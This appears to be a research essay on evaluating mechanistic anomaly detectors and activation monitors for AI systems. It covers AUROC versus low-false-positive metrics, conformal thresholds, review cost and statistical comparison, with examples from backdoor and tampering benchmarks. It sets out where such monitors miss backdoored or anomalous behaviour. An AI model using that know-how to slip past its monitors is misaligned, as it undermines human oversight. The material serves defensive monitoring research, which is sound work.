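Neither how easily a layer can be modelled nor how well detectors agree is a safe basis for choosing a layer. An early layer may be easy to model because it contains little information about which rule the network will follow. Agreement favours whichever type of detector is most common among the candidates. On Mistral's NLI task, the Mahalanobis distance and local outlier factor were close to chance on activations but scored above 0.9 on effect estimates. If most of the candidates used activations, agreement could therefore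 lead the user to a bad detector.

Roger and colleagues tuned their training settings so that the model predicted the measurements well, which requires no knowledge of the true answers. This is a reasonable way to get a competent model, but it doesn't guarantee a good detector. EleutherAI found another possible signal, the variance of the model's outputs, which a user can estimate without anomaly labels. But that variance explained only about 21 per cent of the variation in the distance between Alice's and Bob's activations.

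Trusted data are more useful for checking false alarms. A builder can fit the detector on the easiest trusted questions and see whether it flags the harder ones. *Training-Free Model Selection and Domain-Aware Score Calibration for First-Shot Anomalous Sound Detection* (2026) similarly uses only normal audio to choose a detector that behaves consistently across recording conditions. But a detector that gives random scores would also pass this check. To find out whether a detector catches anything, the builder needs known anomalies, which should come from tasks that don't count towards the final result.

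### A selection procedure

*An Open-Access Benchmark of Statistical and Machine-Learning Anomaly Detection Methods* (2025), which covers batteries, tunes detectors on datasets with labelled anomalies, then applies the settings with the best average result to separate test datasets. This approach could be adapted for mechanistic anomaly detection.

1. Divide the tasks into development and test tasks before running any detector. Keep similar tasks together, since tuning on Addition and testing on Subtraction would prove little. If possible, keep a model aside too.
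2. Use labels from the development tasks to choose the features, the layer or rule for combining layers, the other settings and the direction of the score.
3. On each test task, fit the detector on one part of the trusted data. Use another part for any adjustment the task needs, such as putting the layers' scores on the same scale.
4. Run the chosen detector once on the test tasks and publish every result, including those below 0.5. If the best layer for each task is of interest, report it separately as a ceiling.

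The image backdoor ratings that Keenan and colleagues report for their three online versions give an idea of how much performance might be lost in step 2. We can hold out each dataset in turn, choose the version with the best average rating on the other three, and check that version's rating on the held-out dataset.

| Held-out dataset | Version chosen | Its rating | Best version's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
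| CIFAR-10 | Class-clustered concordance | 0.938 | 0.963 |
| CIFAR-100 | Class-clustered concordance | 0.919 | 0.940 |
| GTSRB | Class-clustered concordance | 0.939 | 0.976 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Class-clustered correlation | 0.831 | 0.914 |

The procedure never picks the best version. Its choices average 0.908 over all 25 combinations of attack and dataset, compared with 0.928 for the single version that did best overall and 0.949 for the best version on each dataset. All these ratings rely on thresholds chosen with labels. The 0.908 average is still well above the 0.833 of STRIP, the strongest competing method, so functional attribution leads in these tests even when labels aren't used to choose a version.

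## Choosing the metric: AUROC, partial AUROC and detection at a fixed false positive rate

Once its settings are fixed, a detector gives each input in the test set an anomaly score. A metric then summarizes these scores in a single number so that detectors can be compared. The quirky-model, tampering and language-model backdoor benchmarks all use AUROC. It is a reasonable default, but two detectors with the same AUROC can perform very differently at the false positive rates a user would accept.

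### Why these benchmarks use AUROC

AUROC is attractive mainly because it requires no threshold. In an appendix on their metric, Roger and colleagues treat finding a good threshold as a separate problem from building a good detector. None of their techniques produces a calibrated probe, one whose outputs match real probabilities, so 0.5 would be an arbitrary threshold.

AUROC also has the advantage of not depending on the share of anomalies in the test set. Precision, the share of flagged inputs that are anomalous, does depend on it, so it would have gone up when Roger and colleagues raised the share of fake positives in the diamond validation set.

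The true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate shares both of these advantages with the AUROC. It doesn't depend on the share of anomalies, because each rate is computed from only the normal or only the anomalous inputs. The evaluator can read it off the ROC curve, so the detector's builder doesn't have to supply a threshold. The AUROC, by contrast, summarises the whole curve, including parts that nobody would use.

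### Two detectors with the same AUROC

Suppose that normal inputs have Gaussian anomaly scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Detector A gives anomalies scores with mean 1.81 and standard deviation 1. Detector B gives them scores with mean 2.86 and standard deviation 2.

If anomalies have mean μ and standard deviation σ, the difference between a random anomaly's score and a random normal input's score is Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ² + 1. The AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive:

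AUROC = Φ( μ / √(σ² + 1) ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below x. For A this is Φ(1.81/√2), and for B it is Φ(2.86/√5). Both are 0.90.

A threshold t gives a false positive rate of 1 − Φ(t) and a true positive rate of Φ((μ − t)/σ). The table gives values along the two ROC curves from left to right.

| False positive rate | A catches | B catches |
|---|---|---|
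| 0.01% | 3% | 33% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 45% |
| 1% | 30% | 61% |
| 5% | 57% | 73% |
| 10% | 70% | 79% |
| 22.4% | 85% | 85% |
| 50% | 96% | 92% |
| 70% | 99% | 95% |

At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, B catches twice as many anomalies as A, and at 0.1 per cent it catches more than four times as many. The ROC curves cross at the threshold t where 1.81 − t = (2.86 − t)/2, which gives t = 0.76 and a false positive rate of 22.4 per cent. At higher false positive rates, A catches more anomalies than B.

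B's scores for anomalies are more spread out. Many are far above the score of any normal input, but some are below the average normal score, and B can catch these only by flagging nearly everything. Real detectors' scores may well be distributed this way. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the squared Mahalanobis distance had a variance of 4 for normal inputs and 20 for anomalies, because squaring spreads larger distances further apart.

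B's advantage at low false positive rates barely affects the AUROC, which weights every part of the horizontal axis equally. False positive rates from 0 to 1 per cent can contribute at most 0.01 to the total, and B's lead there adds about 0.003. B gains about 0.022 in total before the curves cross, and A gains the same amount back afterwards. More than half of each detector's AUROC comes from false positive rates above 50 per cent, where a user would be flagging at least half of all normal inputs.

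### What an AUROC guarantees at a low false positive rate

We can work out how little an AUROC might imply. Let x be the true positive rate at a false positive rate of f. To the left of f the curve is no higher than x, and to the right it is no higher than 1, so the AUROC is at most fx + (1 − f). Rearranging gives

x ≥ 1 − (1 − AUROC)/f.

At a false positive rate of f = 0.01, a detector is guaranteed to catch some anomalies only if its AUROC is above 0.99. With an AUROC of 0.90, it could catch anywhere from none of them to about 91 per cent. The upper limit holds because the ROC curve can't fall after f, so the AUROC must be at least x(1 − f), where x is the share of anomalies caught at f.

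By this bound, functional attribution's AUROC of 0.999 on an early checkpoint of the simple backdoor in Gemma 2 2B means that it caught at least about 90 per cent of the scored anomalies at a false positive rate of 1 per cent. With its AUROC of 0.982 on the software-engineer backdoor, it could have caught none at 1 per cent and as few as 64 per cent at 5 per cent. The quantum entropy score had an average AUROC of 0.936 on the quirky Mistral models, so it could have caught none even at 5 per cent. The actual detection rates may be much higher than these minimums, but they can't be calculated from the AUROCs alone.

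An AUROC doesn't give an error rate either. Johnston and colleagues summarise their averages by saying that the detectors beat chance but misclassify many examples. An AUROC of 0.816 means that the detector ranks about 18 per cent of pairs of one normal and one anomalous input in the wrong order. The number of inputs it would misclassify depends on a threshold, which the metric doesn't set.

### Partial AUROC and TPR at a fixed FPR

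The most direct alternative is to report the true positive rate at one false positive rate, such as 1 per cent. This is easy to understand, but the result depends on a single point on the ROC curve. Detector A catches 10 per cent of anomalies at a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent and 30 per cent at 1 per cent, so a benchmark needs a stated reason for the rate it uses.

The partial AUROC covers a range instead. It is the area under the ROC curve from a false positive rate of 0 up to a limit α:

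pAUROC(α) = ∫₀^α TPR(f) df.

A perfect detector gets α, so the raw area is tiny when the limit is low. Dividing by α turns it into the average true positive rate over the range, with a maximum of 1. A detector that guesses gets an area of α²/2, which is α/2 after the division. The standardised partial AUROC rescales the area so that guessing gives 0.5 and perfection gives 1, as with the ordinary AUROC:

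½ [ 1 + (pAUROC(α) − α²/2) / (α − α²/2) ].

For A and B, numerical integration gives these values.

| Metric | Guessing | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw area up to 1% FPR | 0.00005 | 0.0021 | 0.0054 |
| Average TPR up to 1% FPR | 0.005 | 0.21 | 0.54 |
| Standardised, up to 1% FPR | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Raw area up to 10% FPR | 0.005 | 0.053 | 0.071 |
| Average TPR up to 10% FPR | 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
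| Standardised, up to 10% FPR | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.85 |

B scores higher than A in every row, but the values depend far more on the definition than on the detector. The label "AUROC at low FPR" fits every row, yet A's values range from 0.002 to 0.75, so readers can't interpret a value with that label unless they also know the FPR range and the scaling. For example, if one paper reported A's standardised value up to 10 per cent FPR (0.75) and another reported B's average up to 1 per cent (0.54), a reader who took both for the same metric would conclude that A was much better.

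A high limit can also obscure poor detection at low false positive rates. Within its range, a partial AUROC weights all false positive rates equally, just as the full AUROC does. With a limit of 10 per cent, nine tenths of the range lies above 1 per cent. If a user can tolerate only 0.1 per cent, this partial AUROC mostly measures detection at rates that are too high, much as the full AUROC does.

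### The precedent in membership inference

Researchers studying privacy attacks debated this choice of metric several years ago. A membership inference attack tries to determine whether a particular example was in a model's training data. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, argued that researchers should judge these attacks by their true positive rate at very low false positive rates, such as 0.1 or 0.001 per cent. They noted that many areas of computer security already designed methods for low false positive rates.

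Their main example is a simple attack that labels an example a member if the model's loss on it is low. On an image classifier trained on half of CIFAR-10, the attack was right about 60 per cent of the time on a balanced test. But among the 1 per cent of examples with the lowest loss, where it was most confident, it was right only 48 per cent of the time, and at any false positive rate below 20 per cent it did no better than chance. Its accuracy came from the examples with the highest loss, which were almost never members. Another attack with a lower accuracy, 53.5 per cent, did better at low false positive rates.

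They also compare two hypothetical attacks with equal accuracy. One identifies a known 0.1 per cent of people with certainty and guesses for everyone else. The other is right 50.05 per cent of the time for any given person. The first is a serious breach of privacy for some people, while the second is practically useless.

Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting the whole ROC curve on logarithmic axes, which give as much space to the step from 0.01 to 0.1 per cent as to the step from 10 to 100 per cent. They treat the true positive rate at a single false positive rate as an optional summary for quick comparisons. *LeakBoost* (2026), a later study of membership inference attacks, uses both the true positive rate at a low false positive rate and a partial AUROC as its main metrics, and includes the full AUROC only for comparison with earlier work. It argues that the partial AUROC is more stable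 because it measures an area over a range instead of a single point.

Only part of this reasoning carries over to anomaly detection. A privacy attacker can succeed by identifying a few people with certainty, so missed members hardly matter. A detector that catches 1 per cent of anomalies with no false alarms would give little protection against a dangerous AI system. Monitoring needs a low false positive rate because there are many normal inputs and each alarm takes effort to check. A monitor therefore needs a high catch rate at a false positive rate its reviewers can handle, which may be well above 0.001 per cent.

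### Evidence from activation monitors

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) shows the gap between AUROC and detection on real data. It studies activation monitors, which are probes that read a language model's activations and raise an alarm. Unlike mechanistic anomaly detectors, these monitors learn from labelled examples of what they should flag, but the metrics work the same way. Gao compared three monitors on a benchmark of high-stakes requests. One used only the words of the request, one used only activations, and one combined the two. Gao set each threshold on separate data, aiming for a false positive rate of at most 5 per cent.

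| Monitor | AUROC | FPR on the test | TPR on the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 0.940 | 0.3% | 38% |
| Activations only | 0.945 | 1.0% | 50% |
| Both | 0.957 | 0.7% | 64% |

The monitors' AUROCs differ by less than 0.02, but the combined monitor caught 64 per cent of the high-stakes requests and the word-based monitor caught 38 per cent. Part of this gap could come from their different false positive rates, because the thresholds turned out stricter than intended, and by different amounts. The combined monitor also caught more than the activation monitor while raising fewer false alarms, so false positive rates can't explain that lead.

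Gao had required a true positive rate of at least 80 per cent, but no monitor on this benchmark reached it, even when allowed a false positive rate of 10 per cent. Despite a high AUROC of 0.957, one monitor missed more than a third of its targets at the stricter threshold.

The two metrics can also move in opposite directions, so choosing a monitor by AUROC can mean choosing the one that performs worse at the intended false positive rate. In a second task, the monitor predicted whether Llama 3.2 3B would refuse a request. Gao trained one version to maximise the partial AUROC up to a false positive rate of 10 per cent. Its full AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the threshold meant to keep the false positive rate within 10 per cent, the true positive rate rose from 78 to 81 per cent and the false positive rate fell from 8.7 to 6.7 per cent.

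This is weak evidence for training on the partial AUROC, though. Gao had already looked at the test results and calls the experiment exploratory. In a similar version aimed at a 5 per cent budget, the true positive rate fell from 72 to 57 per cent. The experiment supports only the narrower point that a higher AUROC doesn't ensure better detection at the threshold in use.

### The defence effectiveness rating

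For image backdoors, Keenan and colleagues used the defence effectiveness rating (DER) from BackdoorBench. The collection includes defences that alter or retrain the classifier and produce no anomaly score, so an AUROC can't compare them with detectors. The rating needs only the attack success rate and the accuracy on clean images, before and after the defence:

DER = ½ [ 1 + max(0, fall in attack success) − max(0, fall in clean accuracy) ].

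To see what this means for a detector, let a be the attack success rate and c the clean accuracy without any defence. Suppose the detector flags a share TPR of the successful attacks and a share FPR of the clean images that the classifier gets right. A flagged attack no longer succeeds, so attack success falls by a × TPR. A flagged clean image counts as mishandled, so clean accuracy falls by c × FPR. Therefore

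DER = ½ (1 + a × TPR − c × FPR).

When a and c are both close to 1, this becomes

DER ≈ ½ (1 + TPR − FPR).

A one-point rise in the false positive rate thus lowers the rating by as much as a one-point rise in the detection rate increases it. A defence that catches 80 per cent of attacks with no false alarms gets a rating of 0.90, and so does one that catches 95 per cent but rejects 15 per cent of clean images. Few people would consider the two equally useful for a classifier that mostly sees clean images.

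The approximation is the same as balanced accuracy, the average of the share of anomalies flagged and the share of normal inputs passed. Carlini and colleagues object to this metric in membership inference because it treats both kinds of error alike. The full formula can penalise false positives even less. If the classifier is right on only 60 per cent of clean images, flagging an image it would have misclassified does not lower the score, so each percentage point of false positives lowers the score only 0.6 times as much as it would with a perfect classifier.

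A weak attack also limits the rating. A perfect detector, with TPR = 1 and FPR = 0, gets (1 + a)/2, where a is the attack's success rate. If the attack works 40 per cent of the time, the detector gets 0.70.

The rating depends on a threshold, and Keenan and colleagues chose the one that gave each inference-time detector its highest rating. Choosing it this way requires knowing which test images carry the trigger. Assuming a = c = 1, this choice would give the following results for detectors A and B.

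| Threshold | A's rating | B's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the rating | 0.82 (FPR 18%) | 0.84 (FPR 8%) |
| Fixed at 1% FPR | 0.65 | 0.80 |

The two detectors perform almost equally well at their best thresholds, because A's threshold allows false alarms on 18 per cent of normal inputs, which compensates for its weak detection at low false positive rates. At a fixed false positive rate of 1 per cent, B detects clearly more anomalies.

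Choosing the best threshold this way also means that a detector can never score below 0.5, because a detector that flags nothing scores 0.5. STRIP and another inference-time detector, TeCo, both scored exactly 0.500 against the WaNet attack on CIFAR-10. Defences that alter the model can score lower. One of them, ABL, scored 0.124 against the TrojanNN attack, which means it reduced clean accuracy by at least 75 percentage points.

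Functional attribution and STRIP were both scored at their best thresholds, so that choice alone can't explain functional attribution's lead. The comparison with defences like ABL, which ran with their default settings, is less even. The ratings also don't determine the false positive rates. Class-clustered scoring averaged 0.963 on CIFAR-10, which under the approximation puts TPR − FPR at about 0.93, so the average false positive rate could be anywhere from 0 to about 7 per cent.

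### Which part of the curve a user needs

A low false positive rate isn't always the priority. Functional attribution is slow, so Keenan and colleagues suggest first running a faster detector based on activations, with a low threshold for flagging inputs, and then using functional attribution to check only the flagged inputs. The first stage must miss few anomalies. To catch 95 per cent of them, detector A would have to flag 43 per cent of normal inputs and detector B 67 per cent, so A would make the better first stage, although B would be better if alarms went straight to a person.

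Roger and colleagues also discuss thresholds in terms of the share of fake positives a user would accept letting through, with 5 per cent as their example. On the diamond programs, the probe for evidence of tampering let through 3.8 per cent of the fake positives, with an AUROC of 0.93, and the dirtiness probe let through 3.5 per cent, with an AUROC of 0.91.

Those figures don't include the share of real positives discarded, which could be high. If both groups of scores were Gaussian with equal spread, as for detector A, these AUROCs and miss rates would mean discarding about 38 and 47 per cent of the real positives. A developer filtering a large training set might accept that, but someone investigating every rejected example by hand probably wouldn't.

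A benchmark for first-stage filters could therefore report the false positive rate (FPR) at a true positive rate (TPR) of 95 per cent, and one for final alarms could report the TPR at an FPR of 1 per cent or lower. Röchner and colleagues make a similar case for anomaly detection in general. They argue that the AUROC doesn't properly reflect mistakes near the top of the ranking, which often matter most to the people acting on it. They suggest metrics that give the top more weight, such as normalised discounted cumulative gain, which is used to evaluate search engines. Unlike TPR and FPR, however, that metric changes with the share of anomalies in the test set.

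They also consider the objection that having more metrics lets developers pick whichever one makes their method look best. They answer that the application should determine the metric, and that researchers in a field should ideally agree on it for each kind of application. The objection also applies to the choice of a low false positive rate, since a developer who has already seen the curves could choose whichever of 0.1, 1 or 5 per cent ranks their method highest.

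None of the main mechanistic anomaly detection results uses a metric for performance at low false positive rates. Keenan and colleagues mention that a user could set the threshold to give a false positive rate of, say, 5 per cent on trusted data, but their main results don't include the share of anomalies each detector would catch at that threshold.

The choice of metric hardly matters for AUROCs very close to 1.000, because a detector that separates the two groups almost completely scores well on every metric. Most published average AUROCs on the quirky models lie between 0.7 and 0.95, where ranking detectors by their true positive rate at a 1 per cent false positive rate could give quite a different order. Anyone who has kept the anomaly scores and labels can compute the true positive rate at any false positive rate without rerunning the models.

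## Setting a threshold and measuring a low false positive rate

Evaluators can choose a threshold from an ROC curve because they have the labelled anomalies needed to draw it. Users have to set the threshold with trusted data alone, and the false positive rate in use may be quite different from the target.

### Fixing a threshold before seeing anomalies

The simplest way to set a threshold is to score trusted inputs that were not used to fit or tune the detector. For a target false positive rate of 1 per cent, the threshold is the 99th percentile of those scores.

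Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, analyse an exact version of this rule. If there are n held-out trusted scores and a new input scores s, its conformal p-value is

p = (1 + number of trusted scores at or above s) / (n + 1).

The detector flags the input if p is at most the target false positive rate α. A normal input from the same source as the trusted data then has at most an α chance of being flagged, regardless of which detector is used.

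That chance is an average over all the trusted sets the user might have collected, and the user has only one. The true false positive rate varies from set to set, following a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution, where k is (n + 1)α rounded down. The table is based on this distribution with a 1 per cent target. Its last column uses detector A from the previous section, whose scores are Gaussian and average 1.81 standard deviations higher for anomalies than for normal inputs.

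| Held-out trusted inputs | True FPR in the middle 90% of cases | Anomalies that A catches |
|---|---|---|
| 313 | 0.26% to 2.0% | 16% to 40% |
| 1,600 | 0.63% to 1.4% | 25% to 35% |
| 10,000 | 0.84% to 1.2% | 28% to 32% |

To be 95 per cent sure that the false positive rate is below 1 per cent, a user with 313 held-out inputs must set the threshold at the highest trusted score. The false positive rate then averages 0.32 per cent, and detector A catches about 18 per cent of anomalies instead of 30.

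With n held-out inputs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), which is 0.32 per cent for 313 inputs. At a target false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, the rule would therefore never flag an input, however extreme its score. That target requires at least 999 held-out inputs.

### What a shift does to the threshold

This assumes that normal inputs in deployment resemble the trusted ones. If they are harder, their scores might be one standard deviation higher on average. With Gaussian scores, the threshold for a 1 per cent target is 2.33 standard deviations above the trusted mean but only 1.33 above the new mean, so the true false positive rate would be about 9 per cent.

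| Target FPR | True FPR after the shift | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 26% | 5 |
| 1% | 9.2% | 9 |
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 18 |
| 0.01% | 0.33% | 33 |

The stricter the target, the larger the factor by which the user misses it.

The AUROC on the test set doesn't reveal this problem. If the anomalies' scores rise by the same amount, the order of the scores and the AUROC stay the same. In the earlier two-dimensional example, where hard questions lay 3 units from the trusted mean, the AUROC was 0.66. A threshold set for a 1 per cent false positive rate on the easy trusted questions would flag about 55 per cent of the hard normal ones.

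A detector's false positive rate on test data can miss the target used to set its threshold. *MechAudit-40* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector on 40 kinds of attack against five language models. The detector raises an alarm if either of two scores is too high, one from a classifier trained on other attacks and one from a Mahalanobis distance fitted to benign activations. Each score's threshold is set on separate benign data for the same model, with a target false positive rate of 0.5 per cent, so that the two add up to at most 1 per cent. The achieved overall rates ranged from 0.46 to 1.55 per cent. Splitting the target this way should keep the overall rate within 1 per cent, but only if the thresholds are exact and the benign test data match the data used to set them.

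Guo and colleagues also tested the detector on a model for which it had no calibration data, using a threshold from other models and a category of attack it hadn't seen. The AUROC was still 0.915, but the detector caught only 5 per cent of attacks, compared with 78 per cent for unseen categories on calibrated models. The false positive rate was 0.69 per cent, so the failure couldn't be detected from false alarms. Moving the threshold probably wouldn't have helped much, since the false positive rate was already most of the way to its limit. The lack of calibration seems to have made the ranking worse among the highest scores, where the AUROC is least sensitive.

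A partial remedy is to set the threshold on the hardest normal data available. Guo and colleagues used encoded text, long passages, quotations from untrusted sources and harmless discussions of security. On the quirky datasets, the harder trusted questions could serve the same purpose. This helps only with the kinds of normal input that the trusted data include.

### Thresholds that follow recent scores

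Keenan and colleagues mention but don't test another option, an adaptive threshold based on running statistics of the scores seen during use. It could be set 2.33 standard deviations above the mean of recent scores, or at their 99th percentile. Either version cancels a shift that raises every score equally.

The problem is that recent scores include the anomalies. The table shows detector A's false and true positive rates with each version. A fixed threshold would give a false positive rate of 1 per cent and a true positive rate of 30 per cent without a shift, and about 9 and 69 per cent after a shift of one standard deviation.

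| Anomalies among recent inputs | Running mean and standard deviation (FPR, TPR) | Running 99th percentile (FPR, TPR) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.0%, 30% | 1.0%, 30% |
| 1% | 0.86%, 28% | 0.74%, 27% |
| 10% | 0.23%, 15% | 0.09%, 9% |
| 50% | 0.003%, 1% | 0.006%, 2% |

When anomalies are frequent, they raise the threshold so much that most of them go undetected. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) reports the same effect when outliers contaminate a fixed calibration set, usually with fewer false alarms than intended and more missed outliers. If the outliers score lower than normal inputs, as Bob's prompts sometimes do on SciQ, there are more false alarms than intended. For example, if half the inputs were anomalous and all of them scored below every normal input, a threshold at the running 99th percentile would flag 2 per cent of normal inputs instead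 of 1 per cent.

Adaptive thresholds suit deployments where anomalies are rare, but they would look useless in a benchmark where half of the test inputs are anomalous. A threshold set at a running percentile to flag 1 per cent of inputs will do so even if none is anomalous, so it keeps the reviewers' workload constant, but not the false positive rate.

Roger and colleagues set a threshold from unlabelled scores, using a method that requires anomalies to be common. On the diamond programs, they fitted a mixture of two Gaussians to the scores of all apparent successes and treated the lower one as the fake positives. They then set the threshold to let through 5 per cent of that group, which produced the miss rates of 3.8 and 3.5 per cent given earlier. The method depends on the fake positives forming a visible peak of their own, and Roger and colleagues warn that real data might produce several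 peaks.

### How many normal inputs a low rate needs

Measuring the false positive rate takes a second set of normal inputs, separate from those that set the threshold. Keenan and colleagues' language-model tests had 313 clean prompts, so a single false alarm is 0.32 per cent. Seeing none doesn't show that the rate is zero. If the true rate is f, the chance of no false alarms among n independent inputs is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest rate still compatible with the result at 95 per cent confidence:

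f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The next table gives this upper bound, and the corresponding ones when there are some false alarms.

| False alarms seen | 313 inputs | 3,000 inputs | 30,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95% | 0.10% | 0.010% |
| 1 | 1.5% | 0.16% | 0.016% |
| 3 | 2.5% | 0.26% | 0.026% |

Showing that a false positive rate is below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 normal inputs without a false alarm. A detector needs a true rate well below 0.1 per cent to pass this test reliably. With a true rate of 0.05 per cent, it would pass only 22 per cent of the time.

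These counts assume independent inputs. If a builder makes 3,000 prompts by putting ten names into each of 300 questions, a question that triggers one false alarm may well trigger ten, so the bound could be closer to the one for 300 independent inputs.

*NormDetect* (2026), which concerns machine-written web text, reports that the existing detector Fast-DetectGPT flagged 21 of 7,521 human-written documents, 2.8 times the rate for which its threshold had been calibrated. A 95 per cent interval for its true rate runs from about 0.17 to 0.43 per cent, well above the calibrated 0.1 per cent. At the observed rate, a test with only 313 documents would have had a 42 per cent chance of producing no false alarms and missing the problem.

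The same study lists false positives separately for each section of its data and marks every section where the upper bound on the false positive rate exceeds 1 per cent. Mechanistic benchmarks could report rates separately by dataset or difficulty, since a low overall rate can hide one kind of question that the detector nearly always flags. Each section would then need enough normal inputs to estimate its own rate.

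### Base rates and the cost of review

The false positive rate needs to be lower when anomalies are rarer. Suppose a million inputs contain 100 anomalies. A detector with a false positive rate of 1 per cent raises about 10,000 false alarms, so even if it catches every anomaly, only about one alarm in a hundred is real. The table shows the outcome for detectors A and B. Both had an AUROC of 0.90, but B did better at low false positive rates.

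| FPR | False alarms | Anomalies caught by A | Real share of A's alarms | Anomalies caught by B | Real share of B's alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 30 | 0.3% | 61 | 0.6% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 10 | 1% | 45 | 4% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 3 | 3% | 33 | 25% |

None of this shows up in a balanced test set, where about 98 per cent of a detector's alarms would be correct if it caught 61 per cent of anomalies with a 1 per cent false positive rate.

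The tolerable false positive rate is roughly the number of alarms reviewers can check divided by the number of normal inputs. If each check takes a person five minutes, 10,000 false alarms take over 800 hours, or about five months of full-time work. A team with 40 hours can check 480 alarms, so for a million normal inputs it can tolerate a rate of about 0.05 per cent. A much higher rate may be fine if the second check is automatic. At 12 seconds per input, functional attribution would check 10,000 alarms in 33 hours, while running it on all million inputs would take nearly 140 days.

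Whether an alarm is worth checking also depends on the potential harm. If a review costs c and catching an anomaly prevents a loss of L, an alarm is worth checking when its chance of being real exceeds c/L. If one alarm in 300 is real, checking them all is well worth it to stop an agent from deleting a company's backups, but not to catch wrong sums.

Bates and colleagues suggest controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged inputs that are normal, because follow-up costs money. They prove that the standard Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does this with conformal p-values. For a tolerated share q, the procedure sorts the p-values of m inputs from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kq/m, and flags the k inputs with the smallest p-values. When anomalies are rare, it needs a very large trusted set. Flagging 100 inputs out of a million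 with q at 10 per cent requires the hundredth p-value to be at most 0.00001, and a conformal p-value that small requires about 100,000 held-out trusted inputs.

The guarantee again holds only on average. As *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains, the p-values are dependent because they all use the same calibration set, so an unlucky set makes them all misleading at once. This matters most when testing whether a whole log contains any anomalies. Bates and colleagues show that when the log is three times the size of a large trusted set, Fisher's method, a common way to combine p-values, has a false alarm rate of about 20 per cent instead of the intended 5. They also derive a correction.

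### Uncertainty when comparing detectors

Benchmarks often rank detectors by AUROC differences of a few hundredths, which may be smaller than the sampling error. The usual way to estimate that error is the bootstrap, which resamples the test set with replacement, keeping its size the same, and recomputes the metric each time, perhaps 1,000 times in all. The middle 95 per cent of the results gives a 95 per cent confidence interval.

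Roger and colleagues used 1,000 bootstrap samples to compute error bars for three of their tampering datasets, but their error bars for the diamond programs show the standard deviation across the eight dataset variants. A bootstrap over test inputs measures how much the score depends on which examples were in the test set. The spread across variants also includes the effect of retraining on different data, and it can be large. When Roger and colleagues replaced the code model with smaller Pythia models, the results depended heavily on which action templates a variant left out.

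The validation set for the generated stories has 675 examples, but only about 88 are fake positives and 108 are real positives. With so few examples, evidence probing's original AUROC of 0.86 has a 95 per cent interval of about 0.81 to 0.91, by a standard approximation. Daniels and colleagues got 0.96 after retraining, which is outside that interval. Repeated training runs would have given a better idea of the uncertainty than any amount of resampling.

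When two detectors are run on the same tests, their score differences on each test are more informative than a separate interval for each detector, because a hard test tends to lower both scores. Roger and colleagues found that scores on the eight diamond variants were somewhat correlated between techniques, so comparing techniques variant by variant should help there.

Keenan and colleagues used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to compare their best online method with STRIP, for example across the seven attacks on CIFAR-10. The test ranks the paired differences by size and checks whether the larger ones mostly favour one method.

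| Attack | Functional attribution | STRIP | Difference | Rank by size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojanNN | 0.984 | 0.975 | +0.009 | 1 |
| SIG | 0.922 | 0.899 | +0.023 | 2 |
| SSBA | 0.864 | 0.937 | −0.073 | 3 |
| LF | 0.946 | 0.795 | +0.151 | 4 |
| Blended | 0.946 | 0.791 | +0.155 | 5 |
| WaNet | 0.908 | 0.500 | +0.408 | 6 |
| BPP | 0.993 | 0.564 | +0.429 | 7 |

The ranks of the negative differences add up to 3. If the two methods were equally good, each difference would be as likely to be negative as positive, so all 128 patterns of signs would be equally likely. In five of them, the negative ranks add up to 3 or less. The two-sided p-value is therefore 10/128, or about 0.08, so these seven attacks aren't quite enough to show that one method is better.

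Over all 25 combinations of attack and dataset, Keenan and colleagues report p = 0.026 for the online method and 0.00002 for the offline one. The online result is weaker than it looks because they tested the best of their three online versions, chosen on the same results. The simplest correction multiplies the p-value by three, giving 0.078. The 25 combinations also share four datasets and one network architecture, so they aren't independent. Functional attribution has the higher average on all four datasets, but a two-sided sign test on four pairs can't give a p-value below 0.125. The offline result remains significant after correcting for the choice of version, but the objection about shared datasets still applies to it.

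Comparisons of catch rates also need equal false positive rates. *NormDetect* moved the new detector's threshold until it flagged the same 21 human documents as Fast-DetectGPT. The catch rates were then 61.2 and 60.3 per cent, and the interval for the paired difference included zero. The study treats this comparison as a diagnostic only, because the threshold came from the test data.

### Why more inputs don't replace more models

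A test set of 100,000 prompts can measure a detector's performance on one model almost perfectly and still say little about the next model. If AUROCs vary between models with standard deviation σ_M, and sampling n inputs from one model adds an error with standard deviation σ_I/√n, the average over M models has a variance of about

σ_M²/M + σ_I²/(Mn).

More inputs shrink only the second term. Johnston and colleagues report quantum entropy averages of 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama, which give only a rough estimate of σ_M, about 0.10. With one model, the error is therefore at least about 0.10 regardless of the number of inputs, and it takes four models to halve that minimum.

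The choice of what to resample can therefore greatly change an interval. Guo and colleagues report that their detector catches 81.1 per cent of unseen attacks, plus or minus 2.3 points, based on a bootstrap over combinations of attack and model. Its catch rates on the five models were 69, 77, 80, 88 and 92 per cent. If we treat those five as a random sample of models, the 95 per cent interval for the average is about 70 to 92 per cent. The narrower interval suits questions about these five models, but questions about models in general need the wider one.

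### The procedure in order

1. Fix the target false positive rate from the number of alarms that reviewers can check, before looking at any ROC curve.
2. Hold out trusted inputs that play no part in fitting or tuning, including the hardest ones available. A target of α needs at least 1/α − 1 of them, and about 100/α to keep the true rate within roughly 10 to 20 per cent of the target.
3. Set the threshold at the k-th highest held-out score, where k is (n + 1)α rounded down, and flag only inputs that score above it. Don't move it after seeing test results. For an adaptive threshold, fix the updating rule instead and state the share of anomalies in the data it follows.
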